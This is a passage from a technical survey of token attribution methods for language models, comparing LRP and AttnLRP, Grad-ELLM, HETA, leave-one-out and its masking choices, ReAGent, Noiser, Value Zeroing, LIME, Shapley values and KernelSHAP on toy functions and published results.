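If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron with a value of 2 and a relevance of 4, they receive relevances of 6 and −2. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by a number close to zero. The bias $b_j$ also receives part of the relevance, so the input scores add up exactly to the logit only if all biases are zero.

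Between linear layers, networks apply an activation function to each number separately. LRP passes relevance back through this function unchanged, even where the function is flat. Function A is a sum followed by an activation that caps it at 1. LRP passes the output's relevance of 1 back through the cap, and the linear rule splits it into 1/2 and 1/2. This takes a single backward pass and here gives the same answer as integrated gradients.

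LRP also amounts to gradient × input with an altered slope. At $a+b = 2$, the true slope of the cap is 0, but the ratio of its output to its input is 1/2, and LRP in effect uses the ratio. DeepLIFT compares the actual run with a run on a baseline input and, at each activation, uses the ratio of the change in output to the change in input. Sundararajan and colleagues call both kinds of ratio discrete gradients because they are measured over a large step, which can jump over a flat region. They object that the chain rule doesn't hold for such ratios, so the scores can depend on how the network is implemented.

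### Products, normalisation and softmax

The plain rules suit a network built from sums and activations. Transformers contain three other operations that break them.

Attention multiplies an attention weight by a value vector, which carries the information from another token. Relevance can't be divided between the factors of a product as it can between the terms of a sum. Gradient × input assigns the product's full relevance to each factor, so the total doubles, as it did for "not" and "bad" in function B.

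Layer normalisation subtracts the average from a vector and divides by its standard deviation, so it turns both $(3, 1)$ and $(6, 2)$ into $(1, -1)$. Because scaling the whole input has no effect, the relevance scores from gradient × input add up to zero across the layer, whatever the output.

The third operation is softmax, which converts the similarity scores between tokens into attention weights. Every weight depends on every score. If there are only two scores and both are 0, each weight is still 1/2, so the output is nonzero even though there is no nonzero input to credit for it.

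*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and layer normalisation as the places where gradient × input stops conserving relevance. It proposed treating the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants, which makes both operations linear, so the standard rule applies. For example, when layer normalisation is applied to the vector $(3, 1)$, holding the standard deviation at 1 makes the first output $0.5 \times 3 - 0.5 \times 1 = 1$. The inputs get 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to that output. In software, this only requires blocking the gradient through the attention weights and the standard deviation, then running ordinary gradient × input.

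Holding the attention weights constant sends all the relevance through the value vectors and none through the queries and keys, the vectors whose similarity determines where the model attends. A method that does this would tend to undervalue words that matter because they direct attention elsewhere. For example, if a prompt contains "the second name in the list", the word "second" may contribute little content to the answer but still determine which name the model copies.

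### AttnLRP

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extended relevance propagation to the attention weights. Arras and colleagues describe the method as splitting the relevance of every product equally between its two factors, which gives 1/2 and 1/2 in function B.

AttnLRP uses gradient × input to pass the attention weights' relevance back through the softmax. For example, similarity scores of 2 and 0 give attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the larger weight has a relevance of 1, only about 0.24 of it reaches the scores, and none would if both scores were 0. Arras and colleagues therefore say that the rule doesn't conserve relevance, but they justify the loss by treating the missing part as a bias, since softmax has a nonzero output even when all its inputs are zero. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes the AttnLRP rules as locally conserving.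 The two accounts are compatible if the part that softmax absorbs counts towards the total. Because of this loss, AttnLRP's token scores need not add up to the logit.

Relevance propagation also needs a rule for normalisation layers. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), which applies it to models that process images and text, passes relevance through these layers unchanged. This assumes that normalisation changes only a vector's scale and not which parts of it matter.

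Product rules make the dependence on implementation easy to see. C can be written as $a \cdot (b \cdot b)$ or as $(a \cdot b) \cdot b$. With equal splitting, the first version gives 1/2 to each word. In the second, half the relevance goes to the last $b$ and half to the product $a \cdot b$, which divides it again, so $a$ gets 1/4 and $b$ gets 3/4. The two versions differ only in where the brackets are, and it's hard to believe that a word's importance depends on that. One could still argue that two networks with different inner workings call for different explanations, especially if faithfulness means describing how a model reached its output.

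Each new type of layer needs its own rule, and *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) points out that developers can invent any number of types. It instead defines rules for elementary operations, such as addition and multiplication, so any layer built from them works automatically. Arras and colleagues showed that AttnLRP, too, can run as a modified gradient × input, which is faster and simpler than the method's original specialised software.

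In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat and colleagues evaluate their method on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers, and conclude that it is more faithful than the alternatives they tested. They also report that it takes about as much computation as one backward pass.

A test by a different group gives the claim some support. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1-8B 350 questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and measured how well each method ranked the answer's tokens above the rest of the passage. On a scale where 1 is perfect, AttnLRP scored 0.565. AtMan, which perturbs the attention, scored 0.315, and attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers, scored 0.147, compared with 0.113 for random scores. Lan and colleagues' own method, MACS, scored 0.601, but both its score and AttnLRP's have margins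 of 0.03, so the difference is slight. AttnLRP did best when they removed tokens in order of importance and measured the model's perplexity. They had no obvious reason to favor a competing method, which makes AttnLRP's results more credible. The ranking scores use the best step in each generated answer, so they overstate how well the methods perform at a typical step.

Arras and colleagues describe a trade-off that matters more than AttnLRP's exact place among the alternatives. Decomposition methods such as LRP account for the logit itself but have to treat parts of the model as simpler than they are. Plain gradients make no such simplification, but they measure only how the logit would change if the input changed slightly.

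### Grad-ELLM step by step

Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, measures how much each earlier position contributes in the attention layers at the position about to produce the next token. It doesn't carry anything back to the input embeddings.

The method starts from the logit $l_t$ of the token being explained. Since each attention layer adds its output to the running vector, Huang and Chan approximate the logit as a sum of contributions from those layers. They leave out what the feed-forward layers add and treat the remaining steps to the logit as linear.

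For each attention layer, the method then computes four things:

1. The channel weight $w_c = \partial l_t / \partial o_t[c]$ is the slope of the logit with respect to number $c$ in the layer's output $o_t$.
2. The token weight $\lambda_i$ measures the similarity between the current position's query and the key of token $i$. Grad-ELLM rescales these similarities so that the lowest in the text becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
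3. The token's contribution is $\sum_c w_c \lambda_i v_{ic}$, where $v_i$ is its value vector.
4. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0, gives the layer's score $H_i$.

The method sums $H_i$ over a chosen number of layers and normalises the result, once for each generated token.

The rescaling in the second step differs from the model's own computation, which uses softmax. A four-token example shows the effect. The second column shows how much each token's value vector would raise the logit with a weight of 1.

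| Similarity | Value × channel weights | Softmax weight | Grad-ELLM weight | Score with softmax | Grad-ELLM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

Grad-ELLM ranks the first two tokens equally, although the model drew nearly four times as much from the first. Huang and Chan loosen the weights on purpose because softmax tends to concentrate on very few tokens, and they want to reveal others that resemble the attended ones and probably contain similar information. That could help with redundant evidence, but it credits tokens for contributions they could have made rather than those they did make. In their deletion tests on Llama, the version with the original softmax weights did better on average.

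The other two zeros in the table have different causes. The third token counted against the output, but the ReLU sets negative values to 0, so Grad-ELLM can't distinguish opposing evidence from irrelevance. The fourth gets 0 only because the token with the lowest similarity always does.

A high score belongs to a position, and not necessarily to the input word at that position, because a value vector in a late layer already contains information from other tokens. Attention weights have the same problem. The number of layers used is not fixed. Huang and Chan tried 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers and kept the number that performed best for each dataset and model. Using too many layers can add noise, but a user with a new prompt has no performance score to guide the choice.

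### HETA's three terms

HETA, which Pramanik and colleagues (2026) designed for GPT-type models, combines three quite different measurements. The score of token $i$ for a target token is

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ is a gate based on attention. To compute it, the method traces the attention weights through the layers along paths that end at the target position, and multiplies them by the size of the value vectors along those paths. It then scales the gates to add up to 1. A token with no path to the target gets a gate of 0, and so a score of 0.

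$S_i$ measures curvature using the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the target's log-probability. The full matrix is far too large to compute for a real model, so the method multiplies the Hessian by random vectors of +1s and −1s, which can be done without computing the matrix itself, and averages the size of the results. The default setting adds a low-rank approximation and processes the text in windows of 512 tokens. On Llama-3.1-70B, Pramanik and colleagues computed the second-order terms only in the last six layers.

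*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* defines this term inconsistently. The estimator in the main text covers only the second derivatives with respect to the token itself, while the appendix's definition of $S_i$ also includes those that involve other tokens. In the toy function B, the slope for $a$ depends only on $b$. Both words have a curvature of 0 under the main text's version and 1 under the appendix's. Only the appendix's version would detect that the two words interact, which is one of the main reasons for using a Hessian.

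$I_i$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token:

$$I_i = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{P^{(i)}(v)}$$

Here $P(v)$ is the probability of vocabulary token $v$ for the original text, and $P^{(i)}(v)$ is its probability after masking token $i$. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Computing it requires a forward pass on an altered input for each token, so this term is inference-based and HETA is a hybrid of the two families. As with other masking methods, the masked text may be unlike anything in the training data.

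The curvature term concerns the log-probability of the target token, but the KL term covers the entire vocabulary. So a word that moves probability from "crying" to "walking" can raise $I_i$ even if the probability of the target, "barking", stays the same. The two terms also have different units, and the default weights of $\beta = \gamma = 0.5$ don't make them comparable. If curvature is numerically large in a model, it will dominate the score.

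HETA has no equivalent of completeness. Its appendix argues that the scores approximately add up to the change in log-probability from masking the whole context, if the tokens interact little. But the gates add up to 1, so the total is a weighted average of the tokens' sensitivities, and there is no clear reason for an average to match the combined effect of all the tokens. The scores are also never negative, so they can't show that a token counted against the output.

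Combining the terms does not solve the problem of redundant evidence either. Function A is flat at $(1,1)$, so its curvature there is 0. Masking either word alone leaves the output unchanged, so the KL term is also 0. HETA therefore gives both words a score of 0 whatever the gates are, while integrated gradients gives them 1/2 each.

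## Scores from removing or replacing one part of the input

The leave-one-out method scores part $i$ of the input as $f(x) - f(x_{-i})$, the drop in the target score when only that part is missing. Many papers call this occlusion, especially when they blank the part out instead of deleting it. The part can be a token, a sentence or a whole document. *AttriBoT* (2024) scores the sources in a prompt this way, using the log-probability of the model's whole response as the target score. A prompt with 20 sources takes 21 runs, one on the full prompt and one for each source left out.

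Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing a part of the input, which gradient × input estimates, but the result depends on how the part is removed. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) sorts 26 explanation methods by three choices: how they remove a part of the input, which model behaviour they examine, and how they summarise the part's influence. Leave-one-out fixes only the summary, a single difference, so two people can run it on the same model and review and get different scores.

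A negative score means that removing the part raised the target score. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) used negative scores to find words that mislead a sentiment classifier. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", which human raters had labelled very positive, "bonehead" scored −0.82 in a recurrent network. The score is the change in the negative log-likelihood of the correct label divided by its starting value, so erasing "bonehead" reduced the negative log-likelihood by 82%. This division exaggerates effects where the model is confident. A word whose removal lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.5 scores 68, but one that lowers it from 0.6 to 0.3 scores only 1.4.

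### Redundant evidence scores zero

For the toy functions with both words present, leave-one-out gives these scores:

| Function | Scores for $a$, $b$ | Sum of scores | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A = \min(1, a+b)$ | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $B = a \cdot b$ | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $C = a \cdot b^2$ | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |

B and C correctly get the same scores. In A, either word alone keeps the output at 1, so both words score zero, even though removing both lowers the output to 0.

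Long documents often repeat facts, and leave-one-out tests, which remove one region at a time, handle repetition badly. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a benchmark whose builders masked each element of a page, selected the one whose removal hurt the answer most, and discarded ambiguous cases. Of 145 questions about single pages, the benchmark kept 68% of those whose fact appeared once but only 37% of those whose fact appeared more than once. It therefore tests methods on few of the cases in which leave-one-out is likely to fail.

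A low score is also easy to misread. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses leave-one-out scores to label the source of an answer. A passage with at least an average share of the positive scores counts as the source, and the method attributes the rest to knowledge stored in the model's weights. If two passages state the same fact and removing either one changes nothing, all the scores can be zero. The method would then attribute the answer to the model's weights, even though the model may have used the fact from the prompt.

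*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) applied leave-one-out to the written reasoning of models such as QwQ and Qwen3 on maths problems, and found that at most 8.9% of the steps were individually critical. A user might not be able to delete all the other steps together, however. If a model works out an intermediate result and then checks it, each step is dispensable only while the other remains.

Removing both words at once exposes the redundancy in A, because the joint effect of 1 is larger than the sum of the separate effects. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested this kind of comparison on a classifier trained with invented words. Two of the words were interchangeable signs of the same class, and in every test item that contained both, the second word added much less than it would have alone, as expected. Another pair was meant to work only in combination, like function B, but each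 word alone already moved the log-odds by a median of 2.4, compared with about 17 for the combination. Real models may only roughly resemble the toy functions, even when researchers plant the pattern deliberately.

Testing combinations of parts is difficult because there are so many. A text of 200 tokens has 19,900 pairs, and a search over pairs would still miss a fact that appears three times. The usual remedy is to use Shapley values, which average a part's effect over many combinations.

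### What takes the token's place

Researchers have at least five ways of removing a token, and each answers a slightly different question.

| Operation | What the model receives | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The other tokens, with later ones moved forward | What if the user had not written this? |
| Mask or unknown token | A marker in the token's place | What if the model knew that a word stood here, but not which one? |
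| Zero embedding | A vector of zeros in the token's place | What if this position held an artificial, empty vector? |
| Blocked attention | Every token, but no other position can read this one | What if this token had no influence on the rest of the text? |
| Plausible substitute | A different word that fits the context | What if the writer had used another likely word? |

Deleting part of the input usually leaves natural text, which is an advantage, but the new text may have a different meaning. For example, deleting "not" from the review "The film was not bad" leaves "The film was bad". The score for "not" is then the difference between the model's outputs for praise and for a complaint, which is larger than the effect of not knowing what the word was. Deletion makes most sense for whole documents, because a user could leave one out of the prompt.

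Replacing a word with a mask token avoids accidentally introducing a new claim. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) prefers this to using zero or average embeddings, and would replace "green" in "He is a green hand" with a mask. It argues that this removes the word's meaning without making the input unnatural. The argument is reasonable for BERT, which was trained to fill in masked words, but much less convincing for GPT-type models, most of which have never been trained on a mask token.

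Zeroing a token's embedding works on any model whose embeddings are accessible. *XU-RS* (2026) uses this method and keeps the sequence length unchanged, so the other tokens keep their positions. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu and colleagues repeated their main comparison with padding tokens instead of zeros to check whether the choice mattered, and their methods kept the same ranking against the alternatives on Llama and Qwen models. They avoided using start and end markers as fillers because these can act as attention sinks, tokens that draw a lot of attention regardless of the text. But Qwen's padding token is also its end-of-text marker, so this precaution didn't fully work there.

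An artificial filler can also do so much damage that the score no longer depends on what it replaced. *OmniTrace* (2026) replaced every token in one random text passage with the same average embedding, and the response's log-probability fell by 1.70 per token regardless of the passage. With blank tokens, it fell by 0.03. These drops multiply the probability of a typical response token by about 0.18 and 0.97, respectively. Leave-one-out with the average embedding would therefore make every passage look important. For video and audio, the two fillers gave similar results, so a filler that works for one kind of input can fail for another.

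Blocking attention to a token keeps it in the input but stops other positions from attending to it. If a position gives three tokens attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) shows that blocking a token in every attention head of every layer is equivalent to deleting it while the other tokens keep their original positions. Blocking therefore measures the effect of losing the token without the shift in position that ordinary deletion causes.

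The equivalence holds only if the token is blocked everywhere. If it is blocked only at the positions that produce the answer, they can still pick up its content from tokens in between that attended to it. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) omits text instead of blocking it to prevent this indirect leakage.

A plausible substitute keeps the sentence natural, but one substitute is an arbitrary choice. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) therefore averages over many:

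$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{v} p(y \mid x_{i \to v})\; p(v \mid x_{-i})$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, $x_{i \to v}$ is the input with word $v$ at position $i$, and BERT supplies $p(v \mid x_{-i})$, the probability of $v$ given the surrounding words. The method skips words that BERT gives less than a chosen probability, which reduces the number of classifier runs. Suppose a classifier gives "The film was dreadful" a 0.97 probability of being negative, and BERT's candidates for the last word are "good" (0.5), "bad" (0.3) and "great" (0.2). If the classifier's probabilities for those versions are 0.05, 0.95 and 0.02, their average weighted by BERT's probabilities is 0.31, so replacing "dreadful" lowers the probability by 0.66 on average.

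This average measures what the word adds to its context. In "once upon a time", BERT would almost certainly put "time" back, so "time" would score close to zero even if the model relied on it heavily. The score is therefore useful to a developer who wants to know which words carry new information, but not to someone asking which words the model used. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* also treats the missing token as unknown, but calculates the response's probability from the language model's own next-token probabilities instead of BERT's.

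### ReAGent

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, use substitutes too, but replace many tokens at once. Their method, whose name is short for Recursive Attribution Generator, explains one generated token at a time. It needs only the model's output probabilities and a second model, RoBERTa, which like BERT can fill in missing words. It starts with random scores for the input tokens and repeats these steps:

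1. Replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores with RoBERTa's predictions. If the target token is still among the model's three most likely next tokens, stop.
2. Otherwise, go back to the original text and choose a random 30% of its tokens.
3. Replace them with RoBERTa's predictions and measure the drop in the target's probability, $\Delta p$.
4. Add $\mathrm{logit}\big(\tfrac{1+\Delta p}{2}\big)$ to the running score of each replaced token, and subtract the same amount from all the others.

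The logit function is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the probability drops by 0.5, the replaced tokens gain 1.10 and the others lose 1.10. At the end, the method applies softmax to the running scores. Zhao and Shan average three runs with different random choices and report that the results were more faithful than those of seven other methods in most of their tests.

Replacing groups of tokens lets ReAGent detect redundant evidence. Suppose either of two words is enough to predict the target, so the probability drops by 0.5 only when both are replaced. In a long text, replacing a random 30% of tokens at each step replaces both words in about 9% of steps. Both words' scores rise in those steps, while an unrelated token's score rises in 30% of them and falls in the rest. Averaged over all steps, the gap between a redundant word's score and an unrelated token's score grows by about 0.14 per step.

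However, the method keeps only one running score for each token and doesn't record which groups caused the drops. If the target needed both words, as in function B, the gap would also grow, by about 0.32 per step. As with integrated gradients, two high scores don't show whether either word alone is enough or both are needed.

The scores also depend on how many steps the procedure runs. A gap of 0.14 per step makes a redundant word's score after softmax about 4 times that of an unrelated token after 10 steps, and about 1,000 times after 50, so the ranking of the scores is more meaningful than their sizes. The algorithm runs its stopping test before the first update, so if the random starting scores pass, the algorithm as written returns them unchanged. Averaging three runs reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

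The procedure takes far fewer steps when RoBERTa predicts the replacement words. In Zhao and Shan's tests on six models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, it took an average of 108 to 364 steps with RoBERTa's predictions and 3,126 to 4,878 with random words. The number of steps was in between for replacements with the same part of speech as the original word. RoBERTa's predictions probably help partly because they make the stopping test easier to pass, since a word that fits the context often preserves the clue that led to the target.

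*ReAGent* describes some settings inconsistently, so anyone repeating the experiments will have to choose them. It gives the maximum number of steps as 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 in different places, and describes the stopping test once with 70% of the tokens and once with five tokens.

### Noiser

Noiser disturbs a token's embedding without replacing it. Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, draw a vector $n$ of random numbers from a normal distribution and add a multiple of it, $k \cdot n$, to one embedding at a time. For each token, a binary search with ten steps finds the largest $k$ at which the model still predicts the same next token. The method then takes the smallest of these values, $k_{\min}$, and applies it to every token in turn:

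$$s_i = p(x) - p(x_i + k_{\min}\, n)$$

where $p$ is the probability of the original prediction. If three tokens tolerate noise of 0.05, 0.4 and 0.8, all three get noise of 0.05. The common scale makes the scores comparable. With its own maximum, every token would bring the model to the edge of changing its prediction, and the drops in probability would say little about which token mattered more. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues repeat the procedure with ten noise vectors, and report higher faithfulness than for nine other methods.

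The limit is meant to keep the altered input close to the text the model was trained on. But it depends on the model's prediction, not on how far the embedding has moved from any real word. If the prediction is very stable, the limit allows a lot of noise, and the altered input can be unlike anything in the training data even though the prediction hasn't changed. The binary search also relies on the prediction not changing back as more noise is added, which isn't guaranteed for a nonlinear model.

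When $k_{\min}$ is small, Noiser partly resembles gradient methods. Adding a small noise vector and adding its opposite have roughly opposite effects on the model's output, and these effects cancel when averaged over many vectors. The remaining effect depends mostly on the curvature of the output. Ten vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions will not cancel exactly, so some of the score may be due to chance.

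Noiser also shares leave-one-out's problem with redundancy. It disturbs one token at a time, so if "dreadful" becomes unreadable, "unwatchable" is still intact.

### Value Zeroing

Changing a token's embedding in a transformer also changes its query and key vectors, and therefore the attention weights. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) argues that this makes altered inputs unreliable for studying how tokens exchange information. It introduces Value Zeroing, which removes only the content a token passes on, by setting its value vector to zero.

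The method works on one layer at a time. To measure how much position $i$ takes from token $j$, it sets $j$'s value vectors to zero in every attention head and leaves all the attention weights unchanged. With the earlier weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, zeroing the first token's value leaves the other two at 0.3 and 0.2, whereas blocking attention would have raised them to 0.6 and 0.4. The score is the cosine distance between the layer's output at position $i$ before and after the change:

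$$C_{i,j} = 1 - \cos(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}, \tilde{x}_i)$$

The cosine distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction. Because the method compares the outputs of the whole layer, the score includes the effects of the feed-forward network and normalisation, which attention weights do not include. Repeating the procedure for every pair of tokens gives a table of scores for each layer. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* multiplies these tables across layers to get one score per input token, as in attention rollout.

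Value Zeroing measures how much a vector changes, not how much a target score changes, so a large change may have no effect on the model's answer. It also can't distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it. But it can give a redundant word a positive score, because removing the word may change the vector even when the final prediction stays the same.

Consistent with these differences, Value Zeroing correlates only weakly with leave-one-out. On BERT, in a test of grammatical agreement, its rank correlation with leave-one-out using an unknown token was 0.26, or 0.31 after fine-tuning. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* takes this as evidence of faithfulness because every other method it compared scored lower. That paper tested only encoders like BERT, in which each token can attend to the whole sentence. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*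 (2024) later applied Value Zeroing to GPT-2, in which a token can attend only to the text before it.

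## LIME, Shapley values and other fits to many perturbed inputs

Leave-one-out misses redundant evidence because it never removes two parts of the input together. Several methods instead remove many parts at once, in random combinations, and work out the effect of each part from the results. They share a recipe:

1. Divide the input into $n$ parts, such as words or sentences.
2. Draw random masks. A mask $z$ is a list of $n$ zeros and ones, where $z_i = 1$ keeps part $i$ and $z_i = 0$ removes it.
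3. Run the model on each masked input and record the target score $f(z)$.
4. Fit a surrogate model, a simple formula that predicts $f(z)$ from $z$, and use its weights as the attribution scores.

The surrogate model is usually linear:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i z_i$$

Here $\phi_0$ is the predicted score when every part is missing, and $\phi_i$ is the amount that part $i$ adds. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call methods that use this kind of formula additive feature attribution methods. These methods differ mainly in which masks they draw, how much each mask counts in the fit, and whether they force most of the weights to be zero.

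### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It works on any classifier. For text, each part is a distinct word, so removing "film" removes it everywhere in the review. LIME then chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

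where $D(z)$ is the distance between the masked text and the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight $\pi(z)$ falls with distance. Ribeiro and colleagues use the cosine distance for text, which is $1 - \sqrt{k/n}$ if the mask keeps $k$ of $n$ equally counted words. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a review that keeps 90% of its words has a weight of 0.96, and one that keeps half of them has a weight of 0.25. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects $K$ words with LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to exactly zero, and then fits ordinary least squares to those words.

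The weighting has a large effect on the scores. In the toy functions, suppose that the input with both words missing has a weight of $w$ and the other three inputs have a weight of 1. The best linear fit then gives these scores:

| Weight $w$ | Scores for $A = \min(1, a+b)$ | Scores for $B = a \cdot b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 0.2 | 1/4, 1/4 | 3/4, 3/4 |
| close to 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

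When $w$ is close to 0, the fit depends only on inputs with at most one word missing, and the results are the leave-one-out scores. A wider kernel gives more credit to redundant words and less to words that depend on each other. The method doesn't determine the right width, so two users who choose different widths could reach different conclusions about the same review.

A linear formula also can't reproduce A or B exactly. When both words are present, both functions equal 1, but the best fit with equal weights predicts 1.25 for A and 0.75 for B. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly nonlinear even near the input. They suggest measuring the fit on the sampled texts and showing it to the user, which seems worthwhile because a heatmap doesn't show when the fit is poor.

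LIME can still expose a bad model. One classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but the words LIME scored highest included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", because the classifier had learned from the posts' headers. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

### Shapley values

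Lloyd Shapley introduced his formula in 1951 to divide a payoff among people who cooperate. Applied to text, the Shapley value of part $i$ is its average effect when it joins a set $S$ of other parts:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ parts, and $f(S)$ is the target score when only the parts in $S$ are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. The value is therefore the average change in the target score when part $i$ is added, taken over every possible order of inserting the parts.

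The two words in the toy functions can be added in only two orders. In A, whichever word comes first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each word averages 1/2. In B, the first word adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each word again averages 1/2. C has the same values as B on these inputs, so its Shapley values are also 1/2 each.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties:

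- **Local accuracy:** $\phi_0$ and the scores add up to the model's output for the full input.
- **Missingness:** a part that is absent from the input scores zero.
- **Consistency:** if a part's effect in a second model is at least as large as in the first, whatever other parts are present, its score in the second model is not lower.

Leave-one-out fails local accuracy, since its scores for A add up to 0 and those for B to 2. The theorem helps rule out arbitrary rules, but it assumes that the explanation should be one number per part. It also applies only once someone has defined $f(S)$, and so decided how to remove a word. Lundberg and Lee define $f(S)$ as the expected output given the words that remain. To calculate it, they often assume that the missing words are independent of the remaining ones, which is untrue of text.

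Shapley values also depend on how the user divides the text. Suppose an answer needs two facts, and a document states the first once, in sentence $a$, and the second twice, in sentences $b$ and $c$. The output is 1 if $a$ and at least one of $b$ and $c$ are present, and 0 otherwise. Sentence $a$ gets 2/3, because it completes the answer in four of the six orders in which the sentences can be added, and $b$ and $c$ get 1/6 each. The second fact therefore gets only 1/3 in total, although the answer needs both facts. If $b$ and $c$ were treated as one part, each fact would get 1/2.

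### KernelSHAP

Computing Shapley values from the definition requires the output for every subset. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP gets them from the same kind of regression as LIME by replacing LIME's distance weighting with

$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

where $k$ is the number of parts that the mask keeps. They prove that least squares with these weights, applied to all masks and without a LASSO penalty, gives exactly the Shapley values. LIME's usual settings do not.

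The weight is infinite for $k = 0$ and $k = n$, which forces the formula to match the model on the empty and full inputs. For the toy functions, this gives $\phi_0 = 0$ and $\phi_a + \phi_b = 1$. The two remaining masks keep one word each and have equal weights. For A, the fit minimises $(1-\phi_a)^2 + (1-\phi_b)^2$, and for B it minimises $\phi_a^2 + \phi_b^2$. Since the scores must add up to 1, the solution in both cases is $\phi_a = \phi_b = 1/2$.

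KernelSHAP puts the most weight on masks that remove almost nothing or almost everything. With 100 parts, the masks that keep or remove exactly one part carry about a fifth of the total finite weight, while all the masks that keep exactly 50 together carry only 0.4%. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) points out that one can either draw masks evenly and apply these weights, or draw masks in proportion to the weights and count them equally. Both methods approach the same solution as the number of samples grows, but they can differ considerably with few samples.

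### Four methods on the toy functions

| Function | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Leave-one-out | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A = \min(1, a+b)$ | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| $B = a \cdot b$ | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| $C = a \cdot b^2$ | 1, 2 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The scores for A differ because they reflect two meanings of importance. Each zero is the effect of removing one word alone, and each half is a word's share of the effect of removing both. The zeros show whether one word could be cut, but they would mislead a user looking for the evidence behind the classification.

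The same two meanings explain the ones and the halves in B, where only the halves can be added up. C differs from B only in the two gradient columns, because the gradient-based methods respond to fractional values of $b$, which no text produces.

The Shapley column is the same for every function, but comparing it with the leave-one-out column recovers some of the lost information. A leave-one-out score below the Shapley value suggests that other parts of the input supply the same evidence, as in A. A score above it suggests that the part needs others to have its full effect, as in B. This check is rough because a word can be redundant with a second word and dependent on a third, and the two effects can cancel.

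### Sampling error

Computing exact Shapley values for 20 words takes about a million model runs, one for each subset of the words, and each additional word doubles that number. Users therefore run the model on only a sample of the subsets, and the scores change from one sample to the next.

The simplest estimate averages over random orders. Each order takes about $n$ runs and gives one observation for every part. In A, each observation is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average over $m$ orders has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{m}$. The standard error is 0.05 with 100 orders and 0.01 with 2,500. For an input of 2,000 tokens, even 100 orders take about 200,000 runs.

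Regression uses the runs more efficiently because each run helps to estimate all the scores. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compares penalised regression with averaging over feature orders on decision trees, including one that used only 3 of 100 features, and finds regression much more accurate. Averaging over a few orders works well only for small or nearly linear models.

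Regression scores vary with the sample of masks, even though the model is deterministic, because the part of $f$ that the linear formula can't reproduce behaves like noise. If each mask keeps each part with probability 1/2 and the typical misfit is $s$, the standard error of a score is roughly $2s/\sqrt{m}$ once the number of masks $m$ is well above $n$. For a 50-word review with a misfit of 1 logit, 400 runs give a standard error of about 0.1 logits, and halving it takes about four times as many runs.

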